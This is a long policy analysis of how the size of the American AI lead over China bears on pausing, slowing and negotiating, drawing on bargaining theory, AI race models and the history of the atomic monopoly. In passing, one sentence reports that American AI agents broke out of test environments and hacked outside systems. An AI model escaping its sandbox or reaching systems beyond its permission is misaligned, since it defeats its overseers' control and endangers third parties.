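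Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland replied that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If that failed, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

The model's results are consistent with Lifland's view of a halt. At the present rate of copying, even a two-year lead would allow a halt of less than two years. A slowdown can last longer, but in Gan's full model it still doesn't add many years. At the slowest steady pace that keeps the United States ahead, 18 months of development would take 47 months, and China would draw level just as the United States finished. That gain of 29 months is more than the year or so the AI Futures Project allows.

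The model can't determine how much time safety work needs. Amodei expects researchers to learn quickly from today's models, which he describes as a gold mine of insight into what goes wrong. Lifland doubts that researchers, even with AI helping them, are only a year or two from knowing how to align AI systems far more capable than people. The United States may have enough time to act alone if Amodei is right about the science, but it doesn't if Lifland is right.

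The measures under discussion in late 2026 would use up little of the lead. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lifland estimated that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Astral Codex Ten had estimated that the safety rules then under discussion would reduce the American advantage by perhaps 1 to 2 per cent. If that meant a 2 per cent slower pace, the catch-up time in the simplified model would fall by less than five days.

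### The case that slowing is cheap

Parrack and ChinaTalk both argue that the United States has room to slow down more than most people assume. Parrack questions whether careful development is slower at all. Forced pauses, failed training runs and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, and a steadier pace might have prevented some of these setbacks. A slower pace would also give American companies time to protect their models from spies.

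The security argument is the stronger one in the model because better security reduces δ. If the United States halved its speed and cut copying by a little over 60 per cent, the gap would stay at one unit and the time available for a halt would rise from 12 months to about 18. But slowing down doesn't improve security by itself, and a company under less pressure might spend the time on something else.

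Another of Parrack's suggestions would work only with better security. Parrack writes that the United States could devote twice as much compute to AI research as China does, use the rest for safety and deployment, and still increase its lead. But by Parrack's own rule, twice the compute gives only about 1.4 times the speed. That would widen the gap if China copied nothing, but at the rate of copying that Parrack's figures imply, the gap would shrink to a little under half its present size.

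ChinaTalk expects that limiting the compute or AI assistance companies may use for research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. It expects a much smaller loss from making companies hold finished models back for longer, which might even widen the true lead because Chinese laboratories would have only older models to learn from. It concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China.

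A small change to Gan's formula supports the point about release delays. Suppose China can copy only from released models, and American companies hold each model for an extra six months while still developing new ones at full speed. China stays six months behind the best released American model, but the best unreleased model is now another six months ahead, so the true lag grows from six months to 12. Ideas and secrets also leak before release, so the actual increase would be smaller.

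Delays of this kind give companies time to test a model before releasing it to the public. They do nothing about accidents inside a laboratory, and they don't slow the growth of AI's abilities, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. A government worried about AI speeding up AI development would gain little from them.

### Whose AI is dangerous?

Using the lead for safety makes sense only if it reduces the danger from both countries' AI. Gan estimates the chance of a catastrophe, such as losing control of AI, as the two countries advance from automating programming to building systems that surpass human scientists in every field. The risk levels are assumptions based on a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe for one country going at full speed, so the comparisons are more useful than the percentages.

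If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent. If the United States halts for 12 months but continues safety research, the chance falls to 29 per cent. Both figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once the first country finishes, perhaps because that country uses its AI to defend against everyone else's. If China's development remains dangerous after the United States has finished, the same halt lowers the chance only from 99 to 94 per cent.

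The timing of a slowdown also matters. The AI Futures Project would ideally have the government cap each company's risk, which would slow development most in its late stages, when AI is most dangerous. In Gan's model, a monthly risk ceiling cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent if the United States has no rival. If China is racing, the ceiling raises the chance from 80 to 97 per cent, because the United States slows just when China's AI, which is highly capable but less safe, can catch up. Slowing more evenly over the whole period avoids much of this problem. Spending 5 per cent of compute on capability research and 25 per cent on safety reduces the risk to 41 per cent.

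The best argument for a deal, even when the leader has time to spare, is that the United States can't make Chinese companies more careful without China's agreement. It can make its own AI safer alone, and slowing down would also hold China back for a while.

### How large a lead is enough?

People in Washington told Qian that the United States should first get further ahead, through tighter export controls and measures against distillation, and would then be more comfortable slowing down. When Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. They seemed to assume that a larger lead is always better, and Amodei calls for a lead "as large as possible".

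Qian thinks the reason is mainly psychological. Americans who fear losing treat each Chinese strength as a threat to the lead, whether or not it affects frontier models. China's large pool of engineers is one example, although most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. As long as people can find another Chinese advantage, they can use "get ahead first" to oppose slowing.

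Qian's question becomes answerable with the model if the government says how long a halt it wants. The table gives the lead the government would need, calculated from the simplified formula at the present rate of copying and at a quarter of that rate.

| Length of halt | Lead needed now | Lead needed with copying cut by three-quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 months | 1.4 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
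| 18 months | 15 months | 5 months |
| 24 months | 35 months | 7.5 months |
| 36 months | Nearly 15 years | 14 months |

The largest figures in the middle column are unrealistic because they assume that a follower can absorb any amount of copied material at once. They still show that extending a lead helps less and less while copying continues. If the AI Futures Project's inputs are right, the United States already has about the lead it needs for a one-year halt. Its present lead would also be nearly enough for a two-year halt if it could stop most of the copying, but if it could not, even the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for would be too short.

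The leader can gain time by slowing the follower's own research as well as by limiting copying. Gan calculates that with a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, a 10 per cent cut in either adds roughly 0.6 months. Chip controls mostly affect the follower's research, while security mostly affects copying. For large changes, security gains more time in Gan's full model. Halving the rate of copying extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity extends it only to 13.3. Gan doesn't estimate what either would cost.

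### What the leader can do without a deal

The more a leader can safely do alone, the less it needs a deal. The United States could probably manage a moderate slowdown by itself. China would then slow down too, without having promised anything, because it would have less to copy. American negotiators would therefore have little reason to make concessions for a moderate Chinese slowdown, and Chinese negotiators would have little reason to make them for an American slowdown that was already planned.

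A deal becomes much more valuable if the United States wants to stop for more than a year, go very slowly for several years, or change how Chinese companies handle dangerous AI. Trump's argument for staying closed and ChinaTalk's argument for regulating alone both reduce the need for an agreement, but they lead to opposite domestic policies.

If the United States paused first to start negotiations, as Lifland recommends, it would lose much of its lead, but not irreversibly. After a six-month halt, China would have closed more than two-thirds of the gap. If the talks then failed and the United States returned to full speed, its lead would recover to about five months within a year, because China would again depend on copying. The risk would be greater if China's own research is faster than the AI Futures Project's inputs imply, or if domestic politics made it hard to resume.

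China might also misread the signal. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes the state-run China Daily, which described the American companies' pacing plan as a coordinated move "to blunt China's AI advance". The newspaper objected that a global safety framework without China would not be global. It also said the two countries should cooperate on risks neither can manage alone, so it objected to the terms rather than the idea.

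On this model, a larger lead makes a deal more urgent. A lead of six or seven months is close to the size at which it would hold steady, so the United States would lose little by waiting a year to negotiate. If Trump were right about a two-year lead and China kept copying at the present rate, half of that lead would be gone in eight months. He would then have a better reason to negotiate quickly than people who accept the lower estimates.

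Even a government that plans to slow down alone has reason to start technical work with China. IFP recommends using the official dialogue to draw up joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare ways to verify restraint, so that an agreement is possible if the two countries later want one. The AI Futures Project warns that without such preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips to convince the other that it had stopped. If the United States waited until its year of spare time was nearly over, it would have to build a verification system while China was catching up.

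## How the size of a lead changes bargaining

The United States could manage a moderate slowdown alone, but it needs China's consent for any rule that binds Chinese companies. The terms each country will accept depend on what it would get if the talks failed, which bargaining theorists call its outside option. A country with a larger lead has a better outside option and can ask for more, as Bessent's argument assumes. But both countries also have to keep to a deal when the lead changes, and some mutually beneficial deals fail for that reason.

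### Why the stronger side gets better terms

The standard model comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), in which the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments fight wars in which both sides lose something. In one of his examples, two people are dividing $100. If they can't agree, they can fight for the whole sum. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning, so it is worth $30 to each on average, and neither will accept less. Fearon calls the splits that give both at least $30 the bargaining range.

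Now suppose that one of them has an 80 per cent chance of winning. Fighting is worth $60 to the stronger person and nothing to the weaker one, so the stronger person's share will be between $60 and $100. The range has moved, but it is still $40 wide, because its width is the combined cost of fighting. In general, if A wins with probability p, and fighting costs the two sides c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, A's share can be anything between

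p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>

For AI, the fight is an unrestrained race. Here p is the share of AI's benefits that the United States could expect to win by racing, and the costs include money, accidents and the chance of losing control of AI. A bigger American lead raises p, which moves the whole range in America's favour, so the premise that a leader gets better terms than an equal is correct. But the room for a deal comes from the cost of racing, so the two countries together have as much to gain from avoiding a race when one has 90 per cent of the power as when they are equal.

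Fearon measures those costs against the value of winning. A government that thinks whoever wins AI wins everything will see a given risk of disaster as small beside the prize, so the bargaining range is narrow. The range is wide if the government thinks both countries could lose control of AI. Much of the American argument about leverage is therefore a disagreement about how dangerous the race is.

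Bargaining also depends on how China sees the danger. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that the Chinese Communist Party has selfish reasons to worry, since an uncontrolled AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. The think tank suspects that Beijing fears an American company rushing out a dangerous model more than it fears China's own laboratories. In that case, an American race is bad for China even if Chinese officials trust Chinese AI.

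Fearon argues that governments can usually compromise over something they can't divide by including other issues in the deal. The United States and China can't share first place in AI, but China might accept second place for a time in exchange for chips or lower tariffs.

### When the lead is about to shrink

If the balance of power is changing, a deal can fail even when both sides know exactly how strong they are. Fearon's example is Germany before the First World War, when German leaders expected Russia to become much stronger. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it had grown. In Fearon's account, a declining power fears the peace it will have to accept later more than it fears an attack. He doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, but thinks it made Germany much more willing to risk one.

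This is the commitment problem. A two-period example, built on the reasoning of Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows when it prevents a deal. Suppose AI is worth 1 in each period, and racing costs each country 0.1 per period. A country's power is the share it would win by racing. The leader's power is 0.8 now and will fall to 0.5. If the leader races now, it locks in its present share for both periods and gets

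2 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 1.4

If it makes a deal instead, the most the follower can offer in the first period is everything, which is worth 1. In the second period the follower could get 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 by racing, so it will not accept less than that, whatever it promised earlier. That leaves at most 0.6 for the leader, and a total of

1 + 0.6 = 1.6

The deal can be worth more than racing, so the two countries can agree.

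Now suppose the leader's power would fall from 0.9 to 0.4. Racing now is worth 2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.6 to the leader. The follower could get 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 by racing in the second period, so a deal is worth at most 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 to the leader, and the leader races. Both countries would have preferred a deal that gave the leader 1.7 in total and the follower 0.3, since racing gives the leader 1.6 and the follower nothing. But the follower would break that deal in the second period, when it could get 0.5 by racing.

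| Leader's power in each period | Value of racing now | Most a deal can give the leader | Can they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, then 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | Yes |
| 0.9, then 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.0 | Yes |
| 0.8, then 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | Yes |
| 0.9, then 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | No |

The obstacle to a deal is the expected fall in the leader's power, not the lead itself. A leader whose power stays at 0.9 can find a deal as surely as an equal can. Powell's general rule is that bargaining fails when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting. In both cases where the leader's power falls, they would save 0.4. They can agree in the case where the follower's outside option rises by 0.2, from 0.2 to 0.4, but not in the case where it rises by 0.5.

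Assuming only two periods favors agreement, because the follower can give up everything only before the balance changes, while the leader would go on losing for as long as the new balance lasted. If there are five periods and the leader's power falls from 0.8 to 0.5 after the first, racing is worth 3.5 to the leader and the best deal 3.4, so this deal fails too. If the fall is permanent but smaller than 0.2, the combined cost of racing to the two countries in each period, agreement is possible however long the future is.

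For the United States, this makes the trend in the lead more important than its size. China's lag averaged about seven months between 2023 and 2025. If the lag and the balance of power both stay constant, China will gain no new reason to break a deal. A constant lag doesn't guarantee a constant balance, which also depends on chips and on how widely each country uses AI. A two-year lead would be much harder to bargain over because it would shrink quickly on Gan's formula, and the United States would be asking for promises that China would soon be strong enough to break.

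Signing early also can't preserve the leader's advantage after its lead is gone. When the leader's power falls from 0.8 to 0.5, it gets at most 0.6 in the second period, whenever it signs. It has to collect any extra gains in the first period, in a form the follower can't take back, such as safety research that China has already published.

### Can a leader lock in its advantage?

The deal fails only if the leader can make its advantage permanent by racing. If racing brings only the current period's share, and the leader's power falls from 0.9 to 0.4, racing is worth 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, while a deal is worth up to 1.5. People who think AI has a finishing line, or who hope, as Anthropic does, to "lock in" a lead, therefore have the most reason to refuse a deal.

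*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) rejects the idea of a durable lead. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that AI capabilities spread so quickly that any advantage gained by dropping safety rules disappears within months. The evidence includes that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months, though such figures are hard to interpret. The argument is stronger for individual capabilities, which Chinese companies have usually matched within a year, than for the overall lead, which American companies have kept by moving on to new capabilities. The example requires an advantage that lasts even after the follower has caught up, which is more than either kind of lead provides.

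If automated research widens the lead, the problem reverses. China becomes the declining power and has to judge whether the United States would keep its promises once it was much stronger. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument here and describes a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one country develops AI far beyond human ability. Fearon notes that a rising power can reduce this risk by limiting the sources of its new strength. For the United States, that might mean restricting the use of AI to build better AI.

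Any chips that China received in exchange for restraint would strengthen it in the next negotiation. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union in 1939, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more. The refusal led to a war that both sides wanted to avoid. Powell shows that such bargains can still work if each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, but that they can fail when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, changes it sharply. A government can sell chips in small batches and stop, but it could not do that with the weights of a frontier model.

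### When the two sides disagree about the gap

Fearon's other explanation for failed bargains is that each side knows things about its own strength that it has reasons to hide or exaggerate. Suppose American officials put American power at 0.8, Chinese officials put American power at 0.5, and each side would still lose 0.1 by racing. The United States will want at least 0.7 and China at least 0.4, which adds up to 1.1 when there is only 1 to divide. In general, no deal is possible if the two estimates differ by more than the two sides' combined losses from racing.

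Such disagreements are likely with AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Even American estimates of the current lead range from a few months to Trump's ten years.

The two governments can't settle the matter by telling each other the truth. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked at once. The Japanese knew more about both armies, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe a Japanese announcement, and explaining the plan of attack would have made it less likely to work. Similarly, an American company with a powerful unreleased model could prove its lead only by giving up some of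 it.

Each side also has reasons to misstate the gap in either direction. American officials can overstate their lead to demand better terms, or understate it to win support for export controls. Chinese officials can claim to have caught up to make the controls look futile, or stress how far behind they are to justify reforms at home. *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’* (Zhou, 2026) reports an academic's warning that China must overhaul how it innovates or risk a decline in power that could affect its leverage over Taiwan. None of these statements is good evidence of the real gap, because the speaker would have a reason to make it whether or not it was true.

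Exaggerating a lead can backfire. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) interpret this as an attempt to convince the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The United States built missiles faster instead. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000.

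### Does knowing the gap make a race safer?

Governments might be expected to behave more sensibly if they knew who was ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that the opposite can happen. In their model, each team has some level of capability and gives up part of it for safety. The team with the most left wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. When everyone knows everyone's capability,

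leader's safety = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

where Δ is the leader's margin in capability over the second team and e is enmity, which runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. With an enmity of 1, a margin of 0.3 means a 30 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, and a margin of 0.6 means 60 per cent. A larger lead therefore makes the leader more careful, and so does less hostility.

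Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and each team's capability could be anything from 0 to 2. By the paper's formulas, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows even its own capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. The risk is highest in the last case because a team that knows its rival is close has a strong reason to cut corners.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so a small advantage makes winning more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In their model, rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, and rivals who learn that they are close take more risks. The first effect is stronger, so open information is safer than secrecy unless a small advantage almost decides the race.

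Two historical cases illustrate the danger of a small gap that everyone can see. President Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so they don't test it, and South Africa's neighbours may have lacked the means to compete anyway.

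Neither paper measures leads in months, so neither can show whether a seven-month lead makes the race close. If AI brings its advantages gradually, seven months may be a comfortable margin, and publishing good estimates of the lead should calm both sides. If the first country to automate AI research wins everything, the race is very close, and each new estimate could encourage both sides to take risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race is more dangerous when the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too, because a country's own caution then does less to prevent one. Carelessness by the loser probably could cause a disaster with AI, since companies in both countries run powerful models.

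### Negotiating while ahead

Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, argue that export controls have slowed China but will only delay its development of very powerful AI, even if American AI remains better. They therefore want the United States to negotiate before China fully mobilises its industry. If Chinese leaders came to see American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule, they could build a 5 to 10 gigawatt data centre much faster than the United States could. Brundage and Werner want the United States to keep competing with China while assuring Chinese leaders that it does not mean to destabilise their government.

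In Brundage and Werner's account, China would mobilise out of fear. An early agreement that reduced this fear might therefore prevent the mobilisation, and with it the shift in power that would otherwise break the agreement. This is a better argument for negotiating early than the hope of fixing favourable terms permanently. Its weakness is that China could reassess at any time, and the United States might not learn of a new building programme until it was well under way.

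The Center for American Progress also wants early talks, but it argues mainly from the shared danger and barely mentions leverage. One of its starting points is a post in which Chinese state television asked for a distinction between a "genuine security threat" and "merely technological competition". The United States doesn't need a large lead to get China's agreement where both countries want to prevent the same disaster, but it does need leverage for rules that would burden China, such as inspections or limits on development.

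Bessent's statements seem to reflect this difference. In May he credited the American lead with making talks possible. On 8 September he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The lead may have been enough to start talks, but Bessent apparently did not expect it to persuade China to restrain itself.

### Widening the lead until China must deal

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations before the May summit, McGuire argues that an eight-month lead is too small. As long as Beijing thinks it can catch up, he writes, it will not accept limits on its ability to do so, or comply with any it does accept. He would confine any dialogue to safety and tighten export controls until the lead reached 18 or 24 months. He argues that China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on both countries, and would comply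 because it expected the United States to detect and punish violations.

McGuire offers some evidence about Chinese intentions. The United States sent technical experts to the only official AI safety dialogue under President Biden, in 2024, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

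The two-period example supports part of this argument. If tighter controls convinced Beijing that it would never catch up, the expected shift in power would disappear and Chinese promises would be easier to believe. But a stable eight-month lead would have the same effect. Extending the lead from eight months to 24 would let the United States demand better terms, but it wouldn't give China more reason to keep them.

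Beijing may also doubt that a lead dependent on export controls will last. Washington has already reversed itself once, over the H200 chip, and the Chinese government could reasonably wait for another reversal. Meanwhile, it is reducing its exposure to the controls. Safehouse Briefing's *China Is Learning How to Be Behind* notes that DeepSeek adapted its April 2026 model to run on Huawei chips, although the company reportedly still trained it on Nvidia chips. McGuire also gives no calculation for the estimate of 18 to 24 months.

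A much larger lead would also make American promises harder for China to believe. McGuire expects China to welcome "even modest constraints" on American AI, but China would have too little leverage to enforce them. The strategists he cites would presumably think such a deal confirmed their view of arms control.

Formal models also give different answers on whether a wider gap is safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an only moderately hostile laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader, so a wide gap helps. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier model in which a wider gap raises the risk when the rivals are very hostile. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind makes developers less safe. A "maximum pressure" campaign would increase both the gap and the hostility, and these results suggest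 that combination is dangerous.

### Staying closed because one is ahead

Many American politicians think any slowdown would help China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", according to TechCentral.ie's *AI looms large ahead of next week's Xi, Trump summit in Washington*. In the same article, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies describes "a prisoner's dilemma at two levels", in which companies and countries both fear falling behind if they slow down and their rivals don't.

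These are arguments against slowing down unilaterally. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. That is a reason to want an enforceable agreement.

The situation may also be less severe than a prisoner's dilemma. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing firms and finds that each would rather stop if the others do, provided the risk of disaster is high enough relative to profits. But when firms can't reliably see whether their rivals have stopped, the result is a war of attrition.

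Trump goes further than Johnson and also objects to joint rules. His position makes most sense if winning is worth almost everything, racing has few downsides, and a victory would last. A deal would then spare the United States almost nothing and might keep it from winning.

His confidence in the American lead weakens this case. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that the United States is ahead of China and will stay ahead. If he is right, no shift in power is coming, and a deal could give the United States more in every period than it would get from racing. The only remaining reason to refuse a deal would be that racing is nearly harmless. Rendall and colleagues deny that, citing the dangers that a rival overtakes the leader, that the race leads to war, and that people lose control of AI.

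A leader can also be wrong to expect that it will win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a choice between pausing completely and racing with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A front-runner that is certain of winning might choose to race, but when nobody knows whether AI far beyond human ability is possible, in some cases neither side can be sure of winning. The 15 per cent is an assumption, and a government that thought the risk was 1 per cent could reasonably choose differently.

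### Waiting for parity

The opposite view is that serious limits will have to wait until China has nearly caught up, because a follower will not agree to lock itself into an inferior position. The Soviet Union's rejection of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, is an obvious precedent. The two-period example gives the same result for a treaty with fixed terms. If the leader's power is falling from 0.8 to 0.5 and the treaty gives it a share of 0.8 in both periods, the follower gets 0.2 in the second period when it could get 0.4 by racing. It will either refuse to sign or break the treaty later.

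Chinese commentators make parts of this argument. Sputnik International's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) relays the view of Chinese experts in the Global Times that Americans on both sides of the debate over slowing AI want to contain China and preserve American technological dominance. The state media demand for proof that rules would apply equally to American companies fits this view. Jonathan Czin of the Brookings Institution told TechCentral.ie that there is "a deeply ingrained suspicion" in China that talks about restraint are a trap to slow it down. These are complaints about unequal terms, and none is a call for China to refuse to negotiate until it catches up.

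Tech Trenches' blog post *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China* defends the parity view more directly, arguing that Washington began to seek cooperation because its chip controls had failed to keep China from the frontier. The timing fits, since Kimi K3 appeared two months before the September summit. But American AI agents also broke out of test environments and hacked outside systems that summer, which gave Washington another reason to talk. Bessent, who led the American side, had given the opposite explanation in May.

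Waiting for parity could mean waiting forever, since a follower can stay seven months behind indefinitely. It could also be dangerous, because in the race models hostile rivals cut the most corners when the race is close and they can see each other's progress. The best time to agree on equal limits might therefore also be when racing is most dangerous.

China has been willing to negotiate on AI without first reaching parity. McGuire acknowledges that it has long wanted an AI safety dialogue, and in September it agreed to an incident channel while still behind. It seems reluctant mainly to accept limits that would stop it from catching up.

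Even in those cases, a deal need not wait if its terms change over time. In the example, the leader could take 0.9 in the first period and 0.55 in the second, for a total of 1.45, slightly more than the 1.4 it would get from racing. The follower would get 0.45 in the second period, so it would have no reason to break the deal then. For AI, such an agreement might let the United States keep its chip restrictions at first and relax them on a fixed schedule as long as China complied.

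## Two American nuclear leads and the negotiations they shaped

Twice since 1945, the United States has had to decide whether to bargain over a weapon that the Soviet Union was years from matching. The first was the atomic bomb, which only the United States had until August 1949. American negotiators offered to give it up in stages, and the Soviet Union refused. The second was a missile whose warheads could each hit a different target, which the United States tested five years before the Soviet Union did. The two countries left such missiles out of their agreement, and the Soviet Union soon had them too. Both leads were longer than the two years that some people claim for American AI.

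### How long would the atomic monopoly last?

On 25 April 1945 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, briefed the new president, Harry Truman, on the atomic bomb. Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum discussed with the President*, wrote that no other country could build one for some years, but that the United States would almost certainly not keep this position indefinitely. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the bomb, cared more about staying ahead, and on 23 April had argued that a continuing American lead would make the country much safer and peace more likely (Groves, 1945, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*).

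In June, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory estimated the American lead in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the head start, and eight to ten to draw even if the United States kept working intensively. The first figure is roughly a catch-up time, and the second is how long the lead would last. The scientists didn't expect secrecy to add much, because Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts by 1940. They also thought the Soviet Union probably had uranium, since it covered a fifth of the world's land.

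Other forecasts ranged from two years to never. The historian Gordin collected many of them in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives the estimate of Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior government science advisers.

| Forecaster | Date | Time until another country's bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | 3–4 years |
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | 3–4 years |
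| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 6 years |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15–20 years, if the Soviet Union worked in secret |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1953 most likely, mid-1950 at the earliest |

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Truman had thought the Soviets would never match the American achievement, according to War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake*.

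Groves made one of the worst forecasts, although he knew more than almost anyone. He had secretly gained control of 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and he thought little of Soviet engineers. The uranium shortage did slow the Soviet project, but uranium turned out to be fairly plentiful, and Stalin could force an impoverished country to put the bomb first. Groves also knew that Soviet spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project, but according to Gordin he seems to have left them out of his estimate.

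CIA analysts made a similar mistake. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes reports from a chemical works in Soviet-occupied Germany that was shipping 30 tons of purified calcium a month in 1947, when the United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity and quantity could only be for processing uranium, and it implied that Soviet factories might be producing up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts instead trusted pre-war geological surveys, which showed too little ore for that. Five days before the Soviet test, they repeated their forecast that the first Soviet bomb would come in mid-1953.

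The forecasters also meant different things by "having the bomb." Some meant a first test and others a working reactor or a stockpile, so they agreed on "five years" for very different reasons. People who predicted five years in 1945 were still predicting five years in 1949.

### Stimson's case for an early offer

In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, written a month after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stimson (1945) argued that whether the Soviet Union needed four years or twenty to build a bomb was "not nearly as important" as making sure that it was a willing partner when it succeeded. He warned that if the United States negotiated on other matters with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", Soviet leaders would grow more suspicious and work harder on their own. An agreement would then be less likely when the United States most needed one.

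Stimson therefore wanted to make an offer directly to the Soviet Union, after consulting Britain. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It would also lock up its existing bombs if all three promised never to use one without the others' consent. He wanted to bring in other countries later, because he thought Soviet leaders would dismiss a proposal from a large conference. He accepted that the Soviet Union might cheat and get the bomb a little sooner, but thought embittering it was the greater risk. He also decided against demanding political freedom in Russia as a condition, because he thought Moscow would resent it.

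Like Bessent, Stimson wanted to talk while the United States was ahead, but he put less weight on leverage. He called American leadership on the bomb a "potent lever" for getting a proposal accepted, but thought using it as a threat would ruin any agreement. He also hoped that early trust would change what Soviet leaders wanted, which would be one answer to the commitment problem. He based this hope on personal experience, writing that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him".

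Franck and colleagues wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place and offer to renounce it, because a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that an agreement required. But if an agreement looked unlikely, they advised keeping the bomb secret for as long as possible. The American lead would then grow, strengthening the country's position in an arms race or in later talks. McGuire's proposal to widen the AI lead before negotiating limits follows the same logic.

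Stimson's successor, Robert Patterson, supported the direct approach. After a cabinet discussion on 21 September, he wrote in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* that he was in "thorough agreement". Truman did not adopt the approach. In November the United States, Britain and Canada jointly called for a United Nations commission, the sort of forum Stimson had warned against. The Soviet Union agreed to the commission in December.

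### Who would disarm first?

Two groups drafted the American plan, one under Dean Acheson of the State Department and the other, mostly technical experts, under David Lilienthal. Their *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, published in March 1946, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and every plant capable of making material for bombs, and would spread the plants among several countries. If a government seized one, other countries would know at once. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a history written for Congress, reports that the experts thought such a government would then need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. That year was the response window, in which other countries could act.

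Acheson and Lilienthal's groups assumed that the monopoly would end. They proposed to end it in stages, starting with uranium mining, then industrial production, then explosives. The United States would disclose the design of the bomb last, according to the plan's cover letter, published by the Nuclear Museum. American plants would stay in place during the early stages, and the United States could keep making bombs until a date the drafters left open, so it would still be ahead if the plan collapsed halfway.

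Lilienthal's experts had not wanted to write about stages, because they thought stages implied distrust of other countries, but Acheson's committee insisted. Bush pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now depended on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies.

Bernard Baruch, Truman's negotiator, presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June. Under *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once a system of control was working and countries had agreed on punishments for violations. No country could veto its own punishment in the Security Council.

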